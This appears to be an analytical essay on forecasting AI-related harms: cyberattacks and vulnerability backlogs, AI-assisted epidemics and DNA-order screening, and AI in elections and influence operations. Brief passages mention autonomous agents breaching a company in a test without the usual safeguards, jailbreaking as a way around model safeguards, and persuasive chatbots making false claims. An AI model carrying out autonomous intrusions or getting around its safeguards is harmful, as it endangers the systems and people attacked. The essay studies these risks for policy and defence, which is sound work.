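In May 2025 the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, a forecast that uses a fixed scale of probability words. On this scale, "almost certain" means at least 95% and a "realistic possibility" means roughly 40–50%.

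| Forecast for 2027 | Probability | Assumption about defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks become more frequent and intense | Almost certain | None stated |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers | Realistic possibility | "A lag, or no change" in protection |
| A divide opens between systems that keep pace and a large proportion that don't | Almost certain | Some adapt and many do not |

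The second forecast combines two conditions. If defenders change nothing, it is a no-adaptation forecast. If they respond late, the harm depends on how late, and the NCSC did not estimate the delay. It also gave no probability that protection would keep up, so readers can't tell how much of the risk adaptation would remove.

The clearest challenge to the forecast so far concerns how quickly AI's ability to carry out attacks would grow. The NCSC thought that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its autonomous agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to a Bloomberg report in Carrier Management (2026), the break-in took hours, while a person would probably have needed weeks. The agents were running without the usual safeguards in a test that OpenAI had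 meant to isolate, so criminals don't necessarily have the same ability. Still, a forecast that is right about defenders can underestimate the threat if the technology advances faster than expected.

### What a count of flaws measures

On 13 November 2026, VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software vulnerabilities, counted 100,222 new records for the year, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another count reached 97,664 the next morning. The total for 2025 was 48,150.

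Forecasters had expected much less. Tenable's *Why the approaching flood of vulnerabilities changes everything* cited a projection of 59,000 vulnerabilities for 2026, with scenarios from 70,000 to 100,000. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reported that by mid-2026 forecasters at FIRST, an association of security response teams, had raised their estimate to about 66,000.

A record means only that someone found and reported a flaw. Many of these flaws had been in old code for years. A jump in records can therefore come with less danger, if maintainers repair flaws that attackers would otherwise have found, or with more, if flaws are reported but not repaired.

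The share of flaws that attackers exploit looks like a better measure of harm. VulnCheck puts it at about 1.4%, but the figure is easy to misread. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) calculates it as:

exploited share = flaws first known to be exploited in a period ÷ new records in the same period

In the first half of 2026, the numerator of this fraction was 495 flaws, some of them more than four years old, so the fraction is not the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw recorded in 2026.

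The number of exploited flaws can also grow while their percentage stays steady. KIberblick gives 1,363 exploited flaws for the year to mid-November, still about 1.4% of the records. If that count is comparable with the 495 for the first half of the year, the pace rose from about 83 a month in that half to about 195 a month since. This increase is uncertain because VulnCheck may have added some older cases in bulk.

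Other catalogs show smaller increases. Cisco Talos, a security research unit, found that vulnerability records rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a monthly pace about two-thirds faster (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

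When the number of exploited flaws grows more slowly than the number recorded, sensitivity appears to be falling, which is the usual sign of adaptation. But much of the fall may come from recording more trivial flaws. Suppose 500 flaws are recorded in a year and attackers exploit ten. The next year, attackers again exploit ten, but AI finds an additional 500 trivial flaws that no attacker wants. The exploited share halves from 2% to 1%, but the harm is the same. Something like this is probably happening. At curl, a widely used program for transferring data, over 90% of the reports in recent years described flaws below high severity.

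VulnCheck also checked 1,061 flaws that people had found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is close to the overall rate. This suggests that AI-found flaws are no more dangerous than others, but the sample contains only reported flaws, and an attacker who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to report it.

The best evidence against a surge in harm is that about 200 flaws were exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, in line with VulnCheck's comparable figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. Adding many trivial records can't distort this count. But the 2026 count covers only half the year, and none of these counts measures damage, since one exploited flaw may affect a single website and another thousands of companies.

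### Fixes released and fixes missing

Microsoft's monthly release in October 2026 contained 1,415 security fixes, compared with an average of about 100 a month before June. Attackers had already exploited one of the flaws it fixed. The number counts repairs, so it is closer to a measure of adaptation than of harm. It shows that a rich company can increase its output of fixes fourteenfold within months, but it doesn't show how many customers installed them.

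Each release also gives customers more to do. When Microsoft issued 570 fixes in July, Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches a Record 570 Security Flaws* (2026) suggested that home users might wait a few days, because security patches often make systems unstable. Waiting helps users avoid this side effect of adapting but leaves them exposed to the flaws for longer.

Open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, often depends on small teams or volunteers. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source projects access to a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source programs for flaws itself and publishes the results. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November.

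| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the AI found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed after the report | 629 |

The figures in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings are bleaker. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. The security researcher Patrick Garrity, in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), called this a "staggering failure". Between September and November, the ledger grew by almost 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

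KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the two sets of figures. The 629 includes every fix that maintainers released after a report, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The 217 includes only ledger entries with the status "fixed". The higher number is the better estimate of repairs, but even by that count, 88% of the reports have no fix.

Some of those unfixed reports do not describe dangerous flaws. The outside firms judged 94.2% of the findings they checked to be valid, but another 3,225 reports went to maintainers without that check. The maintainers of curl rejected 19 of 34 such reports, rated six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine. Another 1,670 findings in the ledger were duplicates, up from two in September. A duplicate may mean that someone else has already repaired the flaw, but it also shows that different people are finding the same flaws, so attackers could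 find them too.

The ledger leaves out repairs that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft make to their own products. Garrity's employer, which sells vulnerability data, has a commercial interest in the subject, as does Anthropic, which sells the models. For a forecast of harm, the figure of 4,866 is best read as a measure of the work waiting for maintainers, who must also spend time on false reports.

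*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, by 22 May. The fixed share has since doubled to 12%, but the number of reports without a fix has tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

### Time to repair and time to attack

Maintainers took about two weeks on average to fix a high-severity flaw that Anthropic reported, according to SecurityPal (2026), and several asked the company to slow down. Attackers' speed is harder to summarize. VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026 give the time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence that someone had exploited it.

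| First known exploitation | Share of the 495 exploited flaws |
|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 23% |
| 1–31 days later | 15% |
| 32–365 days later | 32% |
| More than a year later | 30% |

Faster patching would not have protected the first victims in the top row. An organization that installed every fix within a month of a flaw's publication would have patched about 61% of the flaws before the first known attack. Patching within a day or so would have raised that to at most 77%. Both figures are upper limits, because a fix isn't always ready on publication day and the first known attack may not be the first attack. For almost a third of the flaws, users had over a year to patch before the first known attack.

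Two measures of the time to exploitation have fallen, as the NCSC had expected. VulnCheck's median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The security firm Recorded Future reported a fall from 72 hours to 24 over a similar period, as Carrier Management noted. The two figures can't describe the same set of flaws. VulnCheck's includes old flaws that attackers start exploiting years later, which lengthens the median, and a firm that follows only fast-moving attacks would get a much shorter time.

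Governments and companies have responded by shortening repair deadlines. In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, told federal agencies to repair the most dangerous flaws within three days and to check whether attackers had already got in. The deadline depends on whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. Agencies can therefore leave most of the 100,000 flaws for later.

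People who find software flaws usually give maintainers a set time to repair them before publishing the details. In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut that time from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with flaws reported in January 2027. According to 凤凰网's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), a Chinese news report on the change, the 90-day limit was based on the assumption that a flaw could stay secret for months because two people rarely found the same one. Anthropic will still negotiate longer periods for critical infrastructure, where repairs can take more than 45 days.

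A shorter disclosure deadline cuts the adaptation lag only if maintainers can meet it, because otherwise attackers learn about a flaw that has no fix.

### Which defenders can keep up

Experience with earlier tools gives reason for optimism. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, point out that automated testing programs have for many years found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone, including attackers, could download these programs, but defenders had deeper access to their own systems and the security industry paid for much of the development, so the tools mostly made software safer.

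AI seems to help well-resourced defenders in the same way. In early 2026 a Claude model found 22 flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, report that 14 were high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws that Mozilla repaired in 2025. Old code also contains a limited number of flaws, so Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through them.

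Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect the change to be smooth. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and for a while teenagers could bring down major shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended now and will be at real risk.

Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The 680 open-source projects that received its reports fixed 629 flaws in total. The two totals may count different kinds of problem, but a company with money, staff and control over its own systems can repair far more than volunteers can.

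Unmaintained software is the extreme case. If the company that made a hospital's scanner has closed, there is nobody to receive a report of a flaw, and the cycle stops at the second step. The hospital can disconnect or replace the machine, but it may not be able to afford either, in which case patients would be no safer even if AI found every flaw in the scanner.

The optimistic argument also assumes that defenders have the tools. The NCSC saw only a remote chance (5% or less) that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defense by 2027. Anthropic widened access to its bug-finding models in October 2026, but Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that experts still regarded repair as the bottleneck. A small agency with no security staff can do little about the additional flaws such models find.

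Average patching times hide this divide, and attackers can look for whoever is slowest. If nine organizations in ten patch within a week and the tenth takes a year, the median is a week or less, but the tenth is still an easy target. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, warns in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026) that the harm from such a failure could spread, because an attack on payments or access to deposits could undermine confidence in the wider financial system. She recommends testing whether banks could withstand one.

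### The lag formula on a real backlog

The lag formula gives the unprotected share as 1 − 2^(−L/d), where L is the lag and d is the time exposure takes to double. Google's monthly count of new flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, a doubling time of about 6.4 months. If newly recorded flaws stand in for exposure, the formula gives these results.

| Repair time | Lag | Unprotected share |
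|---|---|---|
| Average fix for a high-severity flaw | 2 weeks | 5% |
| Anthropic's new deadline for serious flaws | 30 days | 10% |
| Anthropic's old deadline | 90 days | 27% |

The 5% figure is hard to reconcile with the 88% of Anthropic's reports that still have no fix. The two-week average almost certainly leaves out flaws that maintainers have not yet repaired. Maintainers had fixed 629 flaws by 2 November, fewer than the 1,596 Anthropic had reported by 22 May, so the lag as the formula defines it was over five months. That puts the unprotected share at 44% or more, although false reports inflate this estimate.

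The formula also assumes a fixed lag, but real repairs wait in a queue, so the lag grows when reports arrive faster than they can be fixed. If a volunteer can fix five flaws a month and receives eight reports a month, the backlog after a year is 36, and a new report waits about seven months.

Another weakness is that the repair times end when the maintainer releases a fix and leave out the wait until users install it, which makes the result too optimistic. But the formula also treats trivial flaws like dangerous ones, which makes the result too pessimistic. It doesn't account for whether attackers exploit flaws during the gap, so the table of exploitation times is a better guide to what faster patching could prevent.

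### How much time the buffer gives

During what Toner calls the adaptation buffer, defenders can use the best models while most attackers have nothing similar. The buffer ends, at the latest, when open-weight models catch up, because anyone can download those and run them without the developer's supervision. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity.

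A buffer of six or seven months is more than enough for a two-week repair, but not for a backlog that is already more than five months behind. If the buffer began with the start of Project Glasswing on 7 April, it would have run out between early October and early November. By then, maintainers had fixed 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

This calculation is rough. Epoch AI's estimate is an average, and the model behind Glasswing may have been further ahead of open-weight models than usual. Attackers may also get help from closed models before the buffer ends, if they can get around the safeguards. But six months could be enough, even without repairing every flaw, if defenders fix the few hundred that attackers are most likely to use and the hospitals and small agencies that run the software install those fixes.

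Each more capable model starts a new buffer, the period before similar abilities become widely available, and maintainers enter it with unfinished repairs from the last one. Companies had years to fix the Year 2000 bug and knew the exact deadline, but defenders against AI-discovered flaws have months and learn that the buffer has ended only when a capable model becomes available for anyone to download.

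## Forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics with and without safeguards

Researchers have asked experts to estimate how much adaptation would reduce biological risk, while Britain's cyber forecasters gave no such estimate for their field. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 study of how large language models might help someone cause an epidemic. The experts gave separate forecasts with and without certain safeguards, so readers can see what response from society each forecast assumes.

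### The event and the forecasts

The Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, to forecast the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
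|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with two kinds of safeguard | 0.4% |

In this scenario, AI companies keep the leading models closed, so that nobody can download and alter them, and defend them against jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules). Major economies also legally require companies that make custom DNA, which researchers can order online, to screen both the order and the customer.

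The 0.4% forecast is a revision of the 1.25% forecast, not the 1.5% one. The experts therefore expected the safeguards to remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points of risk that AI adds, or about nine-tenths. That is a lot to expect, and only part of it is adaptation, because protecting a model changes the threat itself, while screening DNA orders makes an existing model's advice harder to use. The 0.4% forecast assumes both safeguards, so it doesn't show how much screening alone would reduce the risk.

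The forecast also leaves out the downsides of adaptation, such as what suppliers spend on screening, the delays for honest customers, and the research that keeping models closed might prevent.

### Combining the answers

Policymakers need to know the risk when nobody is sure which safeguards governments and companies will adopt. The overall probability is the forecast under each response, weighted by the chance of that response:

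overall probability = sum over responses of (chance of the response × probability of an epidemic given that response)

The example below assumes that AI already enables half of non-experts to make the virus. The adoption chances and the 0.8% for partial adoption are invented.

| Response by 2028 | Chance of the response | Probability of an epidemic | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safeguards | 20% | 0.4% | 0.08 points |
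| Partial or patchy adoption | 50% | 0.8% | 0.40 points |
| Neither | 30% | 1.25% | 0.375 points |
| Overall | 100% | | About 0.86% |

If a new treaty moved the 30% chance of "neither" to "both", the overall figure would fall to 0.6%, even if forecasters' views of the danger and of how well the safeguards work stayed the same. Two forecasters could also agree on every figure in the third column and still give quite different overall forecasts.

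The same rule applies to the study's own baseline. The 0.3% is unconditional, so it should already average over the cases where AI matches the virologists and those where it doesn't. The 1.5% is the risk if AI matched them by early 2026. A forecaster who believes both numbers can give that condition at most a 20% chance (0.3 ÷ 1.5), even if the risk is otherwise zero.

The experts answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME, and most expected AI to match the top team only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Based on the experts' own answers, the forecast for 2028 should then have risen from 0.3% towards 1.5%, though this is a rough inference because each figure is a median and may come from a different person. The conditional forecasts were still usable after the timeline forecast proved wrong, which is a good reason to ask for both.

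### Screening rules and who follows them

The 0.4% forecast applies only if the safeguards exist in 2028. Most leading models are closed, but open-weight models may be only months behind them in biology, as they are in cybersecurity.

Screening has advanced since the experts answered. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must check customers, report flagged orders and use screening software that the government's standards institute, NIST, has verified. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must not run any job that the software hasn't authorized. Violators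 can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and doesn't bind privately funded laboratories. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to private customers.

Other governments are behind, according to Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*.

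| Place | Screening rules in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Binding on recipients of federal research money from October 2027 |
| European Union | Proposed law for all sellers, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue; adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since 2024 |
| New Zealand | Bill stalled over provisions on genetic modification |
| China and India | No national rules, though the largest Chinese suppliers have joined an industry screening scheme |

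American rules may reach further than this suggests, because the United States buys 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA and foreign suppliers must comply to sell there. Mehta and Hopkins think rules covering the whole American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders.

Whether suppliers screen orders is harder to measure than whether the law requires them to. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, June 2026) reported that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers had screening that outsiders could identify. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, from the Washington think tank IFP, estimates that roughly 80% of suppliers must screen to reduce the risk meaningfully. The gap between about 10% and 80% overstates the problem somewhat, since some suppliers may screen without announcing it and the count weights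 small and large firms equally. But voluntary adoption may not close the gap, because suppliers that screen bear costs that their competitors avoid.

The people trying to close the gap don't expect to do so by 2028. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity group Sentinel Bio, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) set the target of more than 80% for 2030. They also want 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous orders correctly in realistic tests, because a supplier can screen orders and still miss dangerous ones. On this evidence, the "partial or patchy" row is the most realistic for 2028, but the study's headline numbers don't cover it.

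Society has already been slow to adapt to synthetic DNA. In 2002 scientists showed that they could build a virus from it. Suppliers formed a consortium to screen orders in 2009, and the US government issued its first voluntary guidance in 2010. Binding rules are due to take effect in October 2027, 25 years after the 2002 demonstration, and will cover only part of one country's market. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) calls this history a series of reactive steps. But most of the steps responded to laboratory demonstrations and new technology rather than to an epidemic, so the adaptation was proactive, though slow.

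### Detecting an outbreak early

Disease surveillance acts later, once people are falling ill. The forecast event requires 100,000 deaths, so health officials can prevent it by containing an outbreak early. Neither of the study's two safeguards includes surveillance, so improving it could bring the risk below 0.4%.

Outbreak detection is currently a weak point. Harvard's Belfer Center finds it too reactive, since public health systems often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread. The center suggests routinely monitoring wastewater and air and sequencing samples. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) goes further, calling the American system structurally incapable of detecting and responding to some classes of threat.

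Surveillance also helps against accidents, which AI safeguards and order screening mostly don't prevent. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the White House's COVID-19 response, told Axios (*A convergence of biological risks*, 2026) that he worries most about an accidental release from a weapons program.

### The sceptics and the laboratory trial

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that research on AI-assisted biological attacks was immature and often speculative. It also argued that a chatbot can give a would-be attacker information, but not the materials, equipment and practical skill an attack also requires. AI models have improved greatly since then, but a high score on a written test is still not the same as competence in a laboratory.

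In 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks and the necessary materials to attempt laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Half had only the internet, and half also had language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed all three of the most important tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

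In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the result.

| Group | Forecast, internet only | Forecast, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no detectable difference. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because virologists have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Experts had therefore expected AI to pass the virology test later than it did, and to help novices in the laboratory too soon.

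The trial gives the sceptics limited support. About five people succeeded in one group and four in the other, far too few to rule out a modest benefit. The trial used models from mid-2025, and much better ones now exist. Active Site also supplied the materials, so the trial measured only the skill barrier. Outside a trial, the difficulty of getting materials depends partly on whether suppliers screen orders, so sceptics who rely on that barrier have a reason to support screening.

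After seeing the results, most forecasters barely changed their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 did not change theirs and nine raised theirs. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The earlier experts had put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. This survey took place after AI had done so, yet the new panel's median was still 0.3%. The panels contained different people, and the second question was slightly broader, since it also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. The new panel may have expected safeguards to work, or may have given the test less weight than the earlier experts said they would. Either way, the earlier forecast of a fivefold jump from 0.3% to 1.5% looks less reliable than it did in 2025.

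### Estimating something that has hardly ever happened

Forecasters usually start from how often an event has occurred. Bioterrorism has been very rare, so the experts had few past cases to go on, and their forecasts differed widely. In the second survey, the median was 0.3%, but the middle half of forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Some respondents thought the danger negligible, while others thought it a serious risk every year.

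A more structured method doesn't remove the problem. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) multiplies six estimates, from the number of people with the means to the likely death toll, to forecast a narrower event, an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or a very small group. Its median annual probability rises from 0.15% to about 1% if AI can coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for the second figure. These medians resemble the Institute's, but they aren't fully independent evidence because the Institute helped run a survey for the report.

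Past forecasts offer little help with calibration. In a 2005 survey for the US senator Richard Lugar, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%, an estimate that neither an attack nor the absence of one could have proved wrong.

Observation corrects such estimates very slowly. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the true annual risk is 0.3% or 1.5%. Ten years without an epidemic would raise the probability of the lower figure only to 53%. Fifty years would raise it only to 65%, and by then the technology would have changed too much for the answer to matter.

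### Why waiting for harm is a poor strategy

Road safety researchers had tens of thousands of deaths a year to study, and countries hit by clusters of cyclones could prepare better for the next cyclone. With AI-assisted epidemics of the size forecast here, the first one society could learn from would kill at least 100,000 people.

If AI does give non-experts the ability in the study's scenario, and the annual risks stay constant, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years is about 12% without the safeguards and 4% with them. Even without the safeguards, there would be an 88% chance of no such epidemic in that decade, so its absence would be weak evidence about the danger, just as the uneventful start of 2000 was weak evidence about the danger of the Y2K bug.

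A government could decide now which test result would trigger stricter rules, much as some economists propose tying help for workers to the severity of job losses. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how a repeat of the laboratory trial would change their estimates. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI, compared with 5% without it, the median forecast probability of a large outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. The forecasters expected lower success rates with AI, of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

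The rules would still have to take effect in time. Benjamin Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) argue in *The time window before biological AI spreads* that developers can hold back a model with dangerous biological abilities while independent experts assess it, but have only a short time to act before the abilities spread. The American screening policy came out 15 months after the deadline in the president's order and gives suppliers and laboratories almost another year before it fully applies. A government that waited for a bad trial result before writing such rules would probably finish them after the model had spread.

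## AI, elections and fraud

Forecasts of how AI will affect elections and fraud can be checked against events much sooner than forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics, because no such epidemic has ever happened. Elections and fraud happen all the time, and cheap AI tools that fabricate text, voices and images have been widely available since about 2023. Reported losses to online crime in the United States have doubled since 2022, while researchers have found little sign that AI decided any national election.

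### The forecasts made before the 2024 elections

In January the World Economic Forum (2024) ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk facing the world over the next two years. Almost three billion people were due to vote in that period, and the Forum linked the ranking to AI's potential to flood information systems with false stories. The ranking came from a survey of 1,490 experts, according to IISD, a policy research institute. The ranking included no probability, no estimate of the amount of harm and no assumptions about how platforms, election officials and voters would respond, so almost no outcome could have proved it wrong.

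Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made a more testable forecast in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), arguing that these fears were overblown. They wrote that people already had far more misinformation available than they read, and that a small, highly partisan minority read most of it, so a larger supply would mostly go unseen. Better fakes would add little because anyone with editing software could already make a convincing one. Personalized messages would still have to reach their targets, and the evidence that tailoring makes a message much more persuasive was weak.

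None of these arguments relies on anyone adapting, so Simon, Altay and Mercier in effect forecast that harm would be low even if society did nothing new.

### What researchers found in 2024

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan checked the warnings against WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they report that 39 of the 78 cases were not meant to deceive anyone. For example, a candidate in California who had lost his voice openly used a cloned one to talk to voters.

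For the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that similar content would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. Much of the misinformation that year did not involve AI. Someone slowed down a speech by Kamala Harris to make her sound drunk or unwell. Someone else cut the word "not" from a speech by the Indian politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project, an American nonprofit, found such "cheap fakes" seven times as often as AI-generated content.

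The best-known American deepfake of 2024 was a phone call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to PolitiFact, it took 20 minutes and $1 to make. AI did not drive the spread of two major false stories about immigrants eating pets and hurricane relief in the campaign's last weeks. In the European elections, the Alan Turing Institute counted only 27 viral pieces of AI content, and VICE reports that the people who saw them mostly already agreed with them.

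These reviews can't include fakes that nobody recognized, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their database may be missing many entries. Their cost comparison also works better for one fake than for a thousand, because a few hundred dollars for each fake made without AI soon adds up, while AI makes the thousandth almost free. They reply that the bottleneck is getting people to see the material, and that AI doesn't make this cheaper.

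### The 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections of November 2026 tested this on a larger scale. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political ads made with AI, counted 33 by May and 164 by early September (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). By October there were 220 ads, and spending on them had reached $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts final spending at $187 million, with Republican-affiliated groups behind 90% of the ads.

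Republicans then lost both houses of Congress. James Talarico, a Democrat whom opponents had depicted in realistic deepfakes, won a Senate seat in Texas. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) describes him as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year.

The losses rule out a huge effect but not a smaller one. Talarico might have won by two more points without the fake ads. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar races with and without such ads. Lowell and Lawrence provided that kind of comparison for the telephone operators, but campaigns don't spread their advertising at random.

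Foreign operations also seem to have had little effect on the vote, though they had become more sophisticated. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two that had used ChatGPT. The Russian one ran a fake research center in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Much of what the center published was the employees' own research. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles with real news outlets.

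OpenAI found that stories placed in established media reached more people than fake social media accounts did, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). This complicates the sceptics' argument. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI didn't help them with distribution. But the Iranian articles were published partly because ChatGPT made them read well enough for editors to print. Attackers adapt too, and these ones had found a way around the distribution problem, although only small and medium-sized outlets ran their articles.

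### How much a message can persuade

Political persuasion usually has little effect, with or without AI. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on campaign visits, calls and mail, and their best estimate of the average effect on vote choice in general elections was zero. In 2020, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck reported 59 experiments on real video ads, in which an ad shifted vote choice by less than one percentage point. The effect of a fake as persuasive as an ordinary ad would therefore be hard to detect in an election result.

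Conversations with AI can persuade voters more than typical video ads do. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had Americans talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. A chatbot supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of typical video ads. One supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters about 10 points.

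*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. The most persuasive combination of methods moved opinions on political issues by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Personalizing the arguments added less than a point, as sceptics had expected. Including many factual claims worked much better, but the most persuasive models also made more false claims.

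These are large effects for political science, but the participants were paid to talk with the chatbot. Outside experiments, few people use chatbots this way. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, and that most questions were factual. If all of that 8% had talked with a chatbot that favored one candidate, and 3% of them had switched sides, about 0.24% of voters would have switched, changing the margin by about half a point. That would matter only in a very close race, though the 8% will probably grow.

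Chatbots' ordinary mistakes may already affect more people than deception does. Researchers found that chatbots were right 92–95% of the time on most questions about voting times, places and eligibility. If each person in the 8% asked one such question, more than a million adults would have received a wrong answer.

### Whether adaptation explains the small effect

If adaptation explained why AI had so little effect on votes, the effect should be larger where protection is weaker. Protection was not obviously strong in 2026:

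- More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no label, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.
- Most state deepfake laws only require disclosure, and there is no federal law on AI in elections. The American Prospect (2026) quoted an election specialist urging platforms to renew the safety commitments they had made for 2024.
- In tests by the Brennan Center, a policy institute, chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracies, but most couldn't recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, sometimes including their own. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes the results.

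Spending on AI ads rose more than 3,000-fold under these weak rules, but no large effect appeared. This fits weak persuasion better than planned adaptation. Some protections probably helped. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant behind the Biden call $6 million, and nobody made another such call on that scale in 2024. AI companies also closed many accounts, but one Chinese-linked operation that OpenAI caught had shown no sign of reaching many people.

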